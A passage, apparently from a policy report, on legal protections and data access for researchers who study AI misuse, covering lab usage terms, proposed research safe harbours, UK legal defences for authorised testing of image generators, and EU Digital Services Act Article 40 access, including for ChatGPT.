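- Anthropic prohibits products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Psychologists often deceive volunteers during an experiment and explain the deception afterwards, but the clause leaves it unclear whether they may do so with Claude.
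- OpenAI forbids work for national security or intelligence purposes without its review and approval. Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting that approval, which could be awkward for researchers with military funding.
- OpenAI also forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their personal traits or a profile of them. That could rule out some research on the warning signs of violence.

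Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modelled on the licences under which universities use commercial software and data. It would explicitly permit genuine research on sensitive topics, subject to ethical oversight. This would help university teams more than freelance journalists, who usually have no ethics committee. The addendum would also need a technical safe harbour, because the lab's monitoring could still flag an account whose holder had a contractual right to send scam requests.

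The study is based on the terms' wording, not on interviews with researchers, so it cannot show how often companies enforce these clauses against them. Longpre and colleagues found OpenAI's enforcement "often lax" in 2024. Lax enforcement lets more research go ahead, but researchers can hardly rely on it when planning a two-year project.

### Would criminals claim the protection?

The obvious objection to a safe harbour is that scammers would claim to be researchers. How serious this problem is depends on when someone checks that claim.

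One option is to let anyone test, but protect only those who can later show that they followed the rules. Longpre and colleagues take this approach for their legal safe harbour, drawing on an earlier proposal to protect people who study social media. A scammer would gain almost nothing from it. Someone who had sent scam messages to real people would have broken the rules on avoiding harm, and probably would not have reported any flaw to the company. The company could still sue, and its promise not to sue researchers would not bind the police.

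Judging conduct afterwards works less well for account suspensions, because a scam network could keep operating if a lab had to leave every suspicious account open until it had investigated. Longpre and colleagues accept that a lab may need to review some exemptions in advance. They suggest that universities, charities or a public body such as America's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource could approve researchers on the labs' behalf. Each organisation would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

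Advance approval keeps out more impostors, but also some honest researchers. A lab could work with only a few organisations and leave out its critics. Approval also takes time, which is a drawback when a charity wants to test a new scam the week it appears.

The paper's most practical suggestion combines the two. A researcher registers a plan before starting, giving names, affiliation, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics the study will cover. Registration does not require the lab's approval. If the lab's monitoring later flags the account, staff look for a matching plan, and the lab can suspend the account if there is none. If there is a plan, staff check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the forbidden requests fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the rules on disclosing flaws. A registered researcher who is suspended can appeal, ideally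 to an independent reviewer and with a deadline of, for example, 30 days.

In the scam study, a criminologist might register 2,000 requests for fake investment pitches, to be sent between January and March. If the account were flagged in February for these requests, the lab would have a good reason to leave it alone. The plan would not protect the account if it began asking how to move victims' deposits abroad. One weakness of the scheme is that an independent expert with no institution would fail one of the checks. Another is that the lab would know in advance which account was testing it.

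The objection is therefore weak against a promise not to sue, but stronger against a promise to keep accounts open. Registration answers most of it and adds only a modest burden. It is unclear how many criminals would try to abuse such a scheme, and Longpre and colleagues called for more empirical work on the trade-offs.

### When the test itself may be a crime

None of these promises is enough for someone testing whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material. In Britain, making or possessing such images is a crime, even if the child does not exist. A tester who asks for one and receives it may have committed an offence. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, pointed out in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* that testers could commit an offence even if the image appeared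 inadvertently.

Developers and child-protection groups have therefore avoided direct tests. Most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to the AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. As a result, they can't be sure that a safeguard works, while offenders can test it as often as they like. The foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

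On 12 November 2025, the British government announced a legal defence for authorised testers, through amendments to a bill that already contained a narrower power to permit tests of child-abuse image generators. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for the bill in the House of Lords, explained that the new version would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

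The defence is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets a minister make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology to find out whether someone made or adapted it to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to create such material. Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover, including making indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults. Fraud is not on the list, so the defence does not cover tests with scam messages.

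The Act does not limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation. In its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The AI Security Institute expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, ministers could also authorise people inside government departments. University researchers are eligible in principle, but these documents mention academics only as experts the government will consult on the rules.

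Ministers will set most of the conditions later. The Act allows them to attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. They can also create offences, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the rules. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. The AI Security Institute is working with the Home Office on safeguards to stop images from leaking and to protect the wellbeing of the people who have to look at them.

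Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to create the defence. A tester is protected once ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations yet, so a charity that runs a direct test still takes much the same legal risk as before.

Authorisation will matter more when section 72 of the Act takes effect, which it had not done by late August 2026. The section makes it an offence to possess a model made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A researcher who downloads such a model to study it could be charged. There is a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the accused would have to prove that it applied.

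The British scheme relies entirely on advance approval, which is the right choice for this material. An abuse image can use a real child's likeness, and it can leak, so a later finding that the tester broke the rules would come too late. Judging conduct afterwards makes sense for scam messages that nobody sends. A minister grants the authorisation, so a lab cannot veto a critic's legal protection. But the defence applies only to criminal offences, and it does not oblige a lab to give the tester access to its model or keep the tester's account open.

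The institute warns that testing models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that offenders run and modify on their own computers. In *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the BBC reports that some campaigners said the government needed to do more.

American federal law gives testers less protection. It treats a sexually explicit computer-generated image as child pornography if the image is indistinguishable from one of a real child. Under section 2252A of the federal criminal code, a person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the authorities. That might help a researcher who received one image by accident, but a systematic test could easily produce three or more.

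In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy does not cover abuse images, and the department could change it without a vote in Congress. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments create safe harbours for responsible tests involving illegal content, and thought these might need to be written into statute to be guaranteed.

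## Vetted access to company data under Article 40 of the DSA

Unlike a safe harbour, Article 40 of the DSA can give researchers a company's own records, if the company runs a very large online platform or search engine such as Facebook, TikTok or Google Search. ChatGPT joined the list of these services as a search engine in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Article 40 could help researchers find out what happens to chatbot-written scam posts and adverts on social media.

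Fraud researchers can meet the systemic-risk condition more easily under the DSA than under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, because the DSA's list of risks includes the spread of illegal content. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, already treats scam adverts as a risk that companies must assess. On 3 December 2026, it announced a provisional finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Millions of deceptive adverts had produced billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to suggest that public figures had profited from an investment. A researcher could use Article 40 to ask how many of the adverts Meta removed were AI-generated, or how long it took to remove them.

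### Two routes to the data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which may give them access through an API or a searchable library. This access lets them study millions of posts, far more than a person could read by hand.

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the company a formal demand called a "reasoned request". According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, applicants must first consider whether public data would meet their needs.

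| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In operation since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who decides | The company | The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Affiliation | None needed | A research organisation |
| Purpose | To help detect, identify and understand systemic risks in the EU | The same, or to assess what companies do about those risks |
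| Free publication of results | Not a condition | Required |
| Example for a scam study | Public posts that promote a fake fund | Users' reports, removed adverts and closed accounts |

Under either route, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than they need.

The Commission set out the procedure for non-public data in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that supplements the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers may request:

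- users' profiles, their networks of contacts, and histories of what they saw and did;
- data that a company uses to personalise recommendations or target adverts;
- the results of tests on new features;
- records of content moderation, including archives of moderated posts and accounts.

Moderation records would be the most useful data for a scam study because they cover material that the company has removed and nobody can still collect from the public site. They might not show whether a chatbot wrote that material.

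### Who can apply for non-public data

Suppose that a criminologist at a Dutch university wants Meta's records of the adverts it removed as investment scams. The application has to satisfy seven criteria, which Coimisiún na Meán summarises. The researcher must:

1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who is funding the research;
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data;
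5. show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate;
6. use the data to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them;
7. promise to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

According to Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025), in *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, "research organisation" covers not only universities but also non-academic institutes and civil society organisations that do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. A fraud charity with a research department might qualify, but a freelance journalist would not. Researchers do not have to be based in the EU.

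Each criterion requires detailed evidence. The criminologist could prove affiliation with an employment contract and independence with a signed declaration. The funding section should give the source, amount and duration of each grant. If the adverts contain personal data, the application must identify a legal basis for processing it and show that the team has assessed the privacy risks. EU law requires a formal data protection impact assessment when the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The team must also justify requesting any data that is available elsewhere, for example by showing that the public version is unreliable.

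Applicants have to describe data they have never seen. To help them, each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds and suggest how researchers might access each kind. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data it does not list. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, describes the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and "highly superficial". Researchers may have to work out for themselves which records a company probably keeps.

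### Who decides, and how long it takes

The criminologist submits the application through the Commission's online portal, either to the coordinator in the Netherlands, where the university is, or directly to the one in Ireland, where Meta has its EU base. The Dutch coordinator adds an initial assessment to any application it receives and forwards it to the Irish coordinator, who makes the decision in either case.

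Most of the designated companies have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, does most of the work. It expects many applications and therefore encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator. It will assess only documents in English or Irish, even if the office that first receives them works in another language.

A disputed application can go through six stages, each with its own time limit:

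| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to send a reasoned request | Coordinator where the company is based | 80 working days after the application |
| Ask for changes to the request | Company | 15 days |
| Rule on those changes | The same coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Coordinator and company | 20 working days after the company asks |
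| Complete the mediation | Coordinator and company | 40 working days |

If every stage took the maximum time, the process would last nearly eight months. It could take longer, because the coordinator may extend its 80 working days if it explains the delay and sets a new date. Either side may also go to court at any point during the mediation. An undisputed request could take about four months, plus whatever time the coordinator allows the company to prepare the data. That might suit a study of how scam adverts changed over several years, but it is too slow for a charity that wants to warn people about a fake trading platform that appeared this month.

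### The request and the company's objections

The reasoned request specifies what data the company must provide, how to provide it, and when access must begin and end. The coordinator publishes an overview of the request on the portal, including the research topic and a description of the data. Other researchers will be able to learn from these overviews once the first applications succeed.

The company can ask the coordinator to amend the request if it does not have access to the data, or if sharing the data would create a significant vulnerability in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. In either case, it must propose an alternative that would still serve the purpose of the request.

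A company that says it lacks access to the data must support that claim, for example by showing that encryption prevents it from reading the messages. The coordinator also considers whether the lack of access is permanent. If the company says that granting access would create a vulnerability, the coordinator weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned security measures already address it. Under the European Commission's rules, commercial considerations may justify stricter conditions of access but do not automatically justify refusing it.

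In the scam study, Meta might object that its moderation records would reveal how its filters detect fraud. This is a reasonable concern, since scammers would pay well for such information. But the coordinator could keep the records on a secure server and leave out details of the filters that the study doesn't need.

If the company disagrees with the coordinator's ruling, it can request mediation. The coordinator may decline to take part and is not bound by the outcome. The researcher may take part only if the coordinator invites them. If the company and the coordinator fail to agree, the coordinator's ruling stands.

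Halil and colleagues objected that, under an earlier draft of the delegated act, the company would choose the mediator and pay for the process, and mediation would not cover complaints about late or inaccurate data. In the adopted version, the coordinator and the company must agree on a mediator, and the coordinator must check that the mediator is impartial. The company still pays all the costs. Mediation still covers only the company's proposed changes, so a researcher who receives a faulty dataset cannot use mediation to resolve the problem.

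### How the data arrives

The coordinator decides how the company must deliver the data, based on how sensitive it is. The company may send the data through a suitable interface to the researchers, who then store it securely. For more sensitive material, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data on a system run by the company or a third party without receiving a copy. The operator must give each researcher a unique login, record who accesses what, and supply enough computing power for the project.

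Companies must also provide the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks explaining each field and logs of changes to their systems. If Meta were to widen its definition of "scam" in March, for example, removals might double in April with no change in the number of scams, and a researcher without the log could mistake this for a rise in scams.

Unless the reasoned request provides for it, a company may not add its own rules on storing or deleting the data, or restrict standard analytical tools, if this could hinder the research. It must tell the coordinator within three working days that access has begun. These terms are good for researchers and leave the company much less discretion than a lab has in its own access programme.

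### No approvals by September 2026

Researchers began testing the procedure before the detailed rules existed. Between March and June 2024, Halil and colleagues sent an access request to the coordinator in each of the 27 EU countries. Six requests concerned companies, including Amazon, YouTube and AliExpress, each based in a different country. The other 21 concerned Wikipedia, which had no EU base listed at the time. All the requests were for statistics on illegal content from 2018 to 2024, such as the number of removals each year and the typical time to remove an item. None were for personal data.

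Twenty-five coordinators replied, after an average of 18.7 days, but none provided any data. Those in Luxembourg, Sweden and Malta first agreed to process the request, then said they could not. Many others were waiting for the delegated act or for national legislation. Twelve replied that Wikipedia was now based in the Netherlands, which the Commission's website had not shown when the team sent the requests. Slovenia's coordinator said that national law prevented it from processing an application in English.

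The study is good evidence that the coordinators were not ready when the DSA became fully applicable in February 2024. It is much weaker evidence of how they treat applications now, because the delegated act took effect more than a year after the last request. The 21 nearly identical Wikipedia requests probably also led to more refusals than ordinary applications would have, since only one coordinator could be responsible for the site.

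Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* describes one of the first applications under the new rules. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams had spread political content on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect through TikTok's API, and for non-public material such as internal moderation guidelines and content that users had reported.

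The team was unusually well prepared for a first attempt. Two members had taken part in a data access pilot hosted by the European Research Council, where several groups discussed how Article 40 might work. The team wrote its security and data management plans to the standards that had won it research grants. It applied through the Dutch coordinator, which passed the case to Ireland.

The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, on five of the seven criteria. It found that the team had not:

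- proved their affiliation;
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements;
- justified the data and period they had requested;
- explained what they could publish without compromising data protection.

They apparently met the remaining criteria, which were funding and the link to a systemic risk. Their topic was therefore acceptable, and the regulator objected only to how they had documented the project.

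The affiliation problem was the most avoidable. Goanta and Iamnitchi both worked full time at universities, but they had submitted proof in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept, which they called "an unfortunate oversight". They had assumed that Dutch administrative law would govern an application made in the Netherlands, but learned that the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion. The regulator did not have to reject the application over such a gap, because Irish law, as set out in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), lets it ask an applicant for more information before it decides.

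Digital Services Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, and the main topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The interest in AI features suggests that some researchers already want to use Article 40 to study generative AI.

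On 16 September 2026, Bruns reported from Weller's lecture that none of the applications for non-public data had been approved yet. If so, no company had delivered any data under Article 40(4). The normal limit of 80 working days had just expired even for an application filed on 19 May. Unless the applicants had withdrawn, the coordinators had therefore either rejected all 49 applications or given themselves more time. Weller explained that the coordinators examine applications very closely and go through several rounds with researchers before they consider approval.

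*Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a 2026 briefing by the Irish law firm Matheson, also treats the first Irish reasoned request as still to come, though the firm expected it soon.

### Enforcing access to public data

The Commission can fine companies that break the DSA up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. So far, its enforcement on researcher access has concerned public data. No applications for non-public data have been approved, so companies have not yet received any reasoned requests that they could fail to comply with.

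X received the first fine under the DSA in December 2025. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses a partly redacted version of the decision, which Republicans on a US congressional committee had published. Of the €120 million fine, €40 million was for obstructing researchers. For the first five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees worked on them part-time. X sometimes asked an applicant for more detail on one point and then rejected the application on another.

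The decision also clarified what Article 40(12) requires of other companies:

- **Cost.** Charging for access unlawfully restricts research if there is no dedicated alternative. X had steered rejected applicants towards its paid API, where the equivalent tier cost at least $5,000 a month.
- **Eligibility.** A company cannot reject researchers merely because they have no institution or live outside the EU. A freelance journalist can therefore use this route.
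- **Scraping.** A company's terms cannot forbid eligible researchers to scrape, which means to copy public pages automatically. Researchers do not need permission first, but the company may block them until they show that they are eligible.
- **Subject.** X had argued that systemic risks concerned the design of its service, not what bad actors did with it. The Commission rejected this as too narrow.

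The last ruling matters most for research on misuse. If X's argument had succeeded, a company could have rejected almost any study of scammers by arguing that it was about the scammers and not the platform.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the DSA. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X promised eligible researchers free access to public data, faster screening, and terms that no longer prohibit them from scraping it. X has six months to make these changes. It must then submit an independent audit and make any further changes the auditor recommends.

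In June, the national coordinators advised through their joint body, the European Board for Digital Services, that the audit arrangements, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient. The Commission clarified several points for X and accepted the plan anyway. The six months end in January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether researchers' applications to X now succeed more often.

AliExpress avoided a fine by offering commitments. The DSA lets a company settle a case this way before the European Commission reaches a final decision, and the commitments then become binding. The Commission lists the settlement among the steps it has taken to enforce access to public data, but its roundtable announcement does not describe the terms.

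The cases against TikTok and Meta, which the Commission opened in early 2024, have moved more slowly. In October 2025, the Commission provisionally concluded that neither company gave researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the concern that burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta disputed that it had broken the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*.

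On 30 November 2026, the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on its tools for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The 2025 findings against Meta covered both these tools and researcher access. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researcher access, so that part of the case appears to be unresolved.

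TikTok's record also shows why approval rates are a poor measure of access. Bruns notes elsewhere that TikTok approved about three quarters of applications, while X rejected about three quarters. But the Commission's provisional findings suggest that researchers who had access to TikTok's system often received incomplete or unreliable data. A researcher who studies scams and receives only half the relevant posts might underestimate the problem without knowing it.

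### Necessary proof or a barrier?

Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose own application failed, defend the strict procedure for non-public data. They argue that a heavy burden of proof is appropriate because Article 40(4) gives researchers access to evidence about Europe's "deepest vulnerabilities". As citizens, they would be disappointed if regulators released such data without strict safeguards. They conclude that applicants should treat the process as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. An incomplete application also takes up a place in a long queue at an authority with limited resources.

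The history of platform research supports some of this caution. Facebook once let outside developers collect users' data on a large scale, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica exploited data that an academic had gathered there. A leaked history of what individuals read and watched could do similar damage, even if the researchers had good intentions. Companies made the same argument against the access rules, claiming that researchers would handle sensitive data negligently. Bruns points out that these companies regularly sell such data, which makes their concern for privacy less persuasive but doesn't reduce the risk to users.

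Halil and colleagues see the delays as a serious obstacle to accountability. The DSA gave researchers a right to request data, but a year after the law became fully applicable they still could not obtain any. The delay hampered researchers who wanted to investigate Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the country's top court annulled amid reports of a coordinated Russian campaign on TikTok. Halil and colleagues called for enforceable deadlines for companies and coordinators, a way for applicants to track their cases, and secure storage for researchers who lack their own. The Commission has since launched the portal they recommended, but fining companies does not make coordinators act faster.

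The case for a heavy burden is convincing for private messages or individual browsing histories, but much weaker for the statistics that Halil and colleagues requested. A table of how many scam adverts Meta removed each month identifies nobody and would be hard to misuse. The delegated act lets coordinators set lighter security conditions for less sensitive data, but the applicant must still meet all seven criteria, and the coordinator still has 80 working days to decide. A faster procedure for aggregate figures would remove much of the delay at little risk to users.

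Applying is also harder for small organisations. A large university can assign a lawyer and a security specialist to an application, while a small fraud charity may have neither. Teams from several institutions need contracts that settle who would be liable for a leak, and a study covering several platforms needs a separate application for each. Shared templates could reduce the work. Marsh and Seiling note that the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, has already produced model data-sharing agreements.

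Rejecting an application because its documents are in the wrong language is also hard to defend as protection for users. Many of the early applicants were probably underprepared, as Goanta and Iamnitchi admit they were, and regulators have since published more guidance. But inexperience less plausibly explains why no application had been approved almost eleven months after the portal opened. Unless later applications succeed, the procedure will have blocked researchers' access, even if that was not its purpose.

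## Whether Article 40 covers chatbots and image generators

Until August 2026, no standalone chatbot was on the DSA's list of designated services, so researchers had little basis for requesting a lab's usage records. ChatGPT's arrival on the list gives them an argument with four premises:

1. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with duties that apply from January 2027.
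2. The designation covers ordinary chat as well as web search.
3. The misuse under study is a systemic risk under Article 34 of the DSA.
4. The records count as "data", and a researcher can ask for them in a proportionate way.

If this argument is right, a vetted researcher could obtain OpenAI's records even if OpenAI disliked the project, which no lab programme allows. The designation itself is secure, but its extension to ordinary chat, which misuse researchers need most, is the weakest part of the argument.

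### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted. The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format". The original ChatGPT did not fit this definition well, because it answered only from what its model had learned in training. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI then added web search, which now starts automatically when a question seems to need it.

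The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". ChatGPT both converses with users and searches the web, and the Commission considers the search function enough to make it legally a search engine. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, OpenAI did not contest this.

There is also little doubt that ChatGPT's search function is large enough. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users for it in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that companies supply these counts themselves and that the Commission does not vouch for the method. But OpenAI would have to be overcounting more than threefold for the true number to fall below the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services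 Act (DSA)* gives a higher count, 185.6 million, for the six months to September 2026.

A court could still disagree with the classification. As of February 2026, no court had interpreted the definition for generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). Mast, who studies the regulation of online communication at Germany's Leibniz Institute for Media Research, considers the Commission's reading defensible in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026). Mast's reasons include that the DSA does not prescribe a format for results and that many people already use chatbots to search. But Mast adds that lawmakers designed the DSA for services that spread other people's content. Chatbots also create content, so some of the rules fit them badly.

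OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán will decide on applications for the company's non-public data. If a researcher applied in the first week of January 2027, the normal limit of 80 working days would end around the end of April.

### Whether the designation covers ordinary chat

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. Much of the misuse probably happens in conversations that involve no search. ChatGPT can write a scammer's biography for an invented expert, translate a staged group chat or generate a fake photograph without searching the web. If the designation covers only search, Article 40 will miss most of this misuse.

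The Commission's announcement doesn't settle the point. It describes ChatGPT as one service but classifies it based on its web search function, and the Commission had not published the full decision when Mast commented on 2 September. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

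The best argument for including chat is that Article 34 requires companies to assess risks that stem from their service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The DSA does not define a related system, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. If chat can be a source of the risks that Article 34 covers, a study of chat has a permitted purpose under Article 40(4). The Commission also said it would gain powers to investigate "any related system" where applicable, but it did not identify ChatGPT's related systems. PPC Land notes that the boundaries between the assistant, its web search, its memory and its adverts are not fixed.

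Earlier designations, however, suggest that the Commission can designate one part of a service without the rest. It designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, an official said in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *DSA European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. WhatsApp's designation in January 2026 was likewise based on the number of people who use its Channels feature. OpenAI could argue that ordinary chat in ChatGPT should be excluded, as Snapchat's private messages were. The comparison is imperfect because a Snapchat user chooses whether to post publicly or send a message, while a ChatGPT user types into a single box and may not know in advance whether the system will search.

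*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), published in *Internet Policy Review* six months before the designation, makes a more ambitious argument. The DSA defines online platforms as a type of "hosting service", a service that stores information at a user's request, but it does not specify where search engines belong. Lorente and Gardhouse class them as hosting services too, because a modern search engine stores queries to improve and personalise its results. ChatGPT also stores prompts, and it resembles a platform because users can build and share customised versions of it, known as custom GPTs. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore call ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform, and conclude that OpenAI should have to address the risks of both.

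The Commission uses "hybrid" more narrowly. It designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, so a custom GPT that poses as an investment adviser does not automatically fall under the rules for platforms, including those on trusted flaggers. A researcher would have to argue that custom GPTs are a related system. Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that the number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown. Without that number, it would be hard to show that custom GPTs meet the threshold for platforms on their own.

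Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it doesn't search the web, because its training compresses information from much of the internet and users get answers to the same kinds of question they would put to a search engine. This is plausible when someone asks how pension funds work. It is much less plausible for the requests that matter most for misuse, such as one for a letter from a stockbroker who does not exist, because the person asking is not looking for information on any website.

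The related-systems argument avoids this difficulty because it does not require chat to be a search engine. It is easiest to make for a conversation that mixes searching and writing, such as one in which a scammer looks up a real fund manager and then drafts messages in that person's name. It is harder to make for an image that ChatGPT generates without looking anything up. If OpenAI resists, resolving this may take years. The Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, for its risk assessment two years after designating it.

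### Whether scams are a systemic risk

Article 34 lists four groups of risk:

- the dissemination of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security;
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

Sexual images of real people made without their consent can fall under several of the systemic risks listed in Article 34. Investment scams are a less obvious fit, because the article does not mention fraud. A researcher studying them could rely on the risk of illegal content or on consumer protection, which the article includes among the fundamental rights.

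OpenAI might reply that ChatGPT does not disseminate a scam message, because it shows the text to one person, who then sends it through another company's service. But Article 34 also covers risks that arise "from the use made of their services", and writing fraudulent messages is a use of ChatGPT. In its decision against X, the Commission also rejected the argument that systemic risks exclude the conduct of bad actors. The precedent is imperfect, because scammers can reach their victims on X itself but not through ChatGPT.

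Another objection is that nobody knows whether the problem is large enough to be systemic. OpenAI holds the evidence, so a researcher who had to prove the scale of the problem first could never apply. The European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025) lists the "detection" and "identification" of systemic risks among the permitted purposes. An applicant should therefore need only good reason to suspect a risk, not proof of its size. OpenAI's reports on scam networks would supply such a reason. The risk must also arise in the EU, so a request for records of a gang that targets only Americans would be harder to justify.

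### What counts as data

Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to "data", a word that neither the DSA nor its delegated act defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that this helps companies because they can choose a definition that suits them. Annabell analysed the legal texts, the companies' data catalogues and ten submissions to the Commission's consultation on the draft delegated act. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 services then designated.

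Several companies wanted a narrow definition of data. Booking.com and Amazon argued that it should cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building tools to record something they do not already log. In the data catalogues that began to appear in November 2025, TikTok, Amazon and Temu mostly listed quantitative data. Zalando, an online fashion shop, offered the widest range, including documents on content moderation.

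Annabell worries that numerical data will become the default and leave out researchers who work with texts and documents. That would be a serious loss for misuse research. A table might show that OpenAI closed 400 accounts for investment fraud in March, but researchers would need the prompts to see how the scammers had worked and the internal guidelines to see what OpenAI counts as fraud.

The final rules give more support to the wider meaning. The delegated act's examples of data include internal documentation and records of changes to moderation, and the list is not exhaustive. Stored prompts, replies and enforcement decisions should therefore count as data. But the study analyses what companies wrote, so it can't show how a coordinator or court would rule in a dispute.

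Meta's objection to creating data is the most difficult one for a prevalence study. OpenAI stores conversations but may not have labelled which ones involve scams, in which case someone would have to classify them to produce a figure. OpenAI has evidently done something similar for its published comparison of scam-spotting with scamming. A researcher could ask for the figures and methods behind that comparison without requiring OpenAI to create new data.

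Even if a record counts as data, a request for it must be proportionate. Slaughter and May expects safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets to limit what researchers can get from OpenAI. Privacy may be the larger obstacle. Olaizola Rosenblat observes that a person may reveal their job, health worries, location and political views in one session. A request for millions of complete conversations should be rejected and probably would be.

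### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

An early data request shows how Article 40 might work for AI. In late October 2025, the first week of the new rules, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked for data on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the fear that news sites will lose the visitors who pay for their journalism. The group had also found summaries that still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor.

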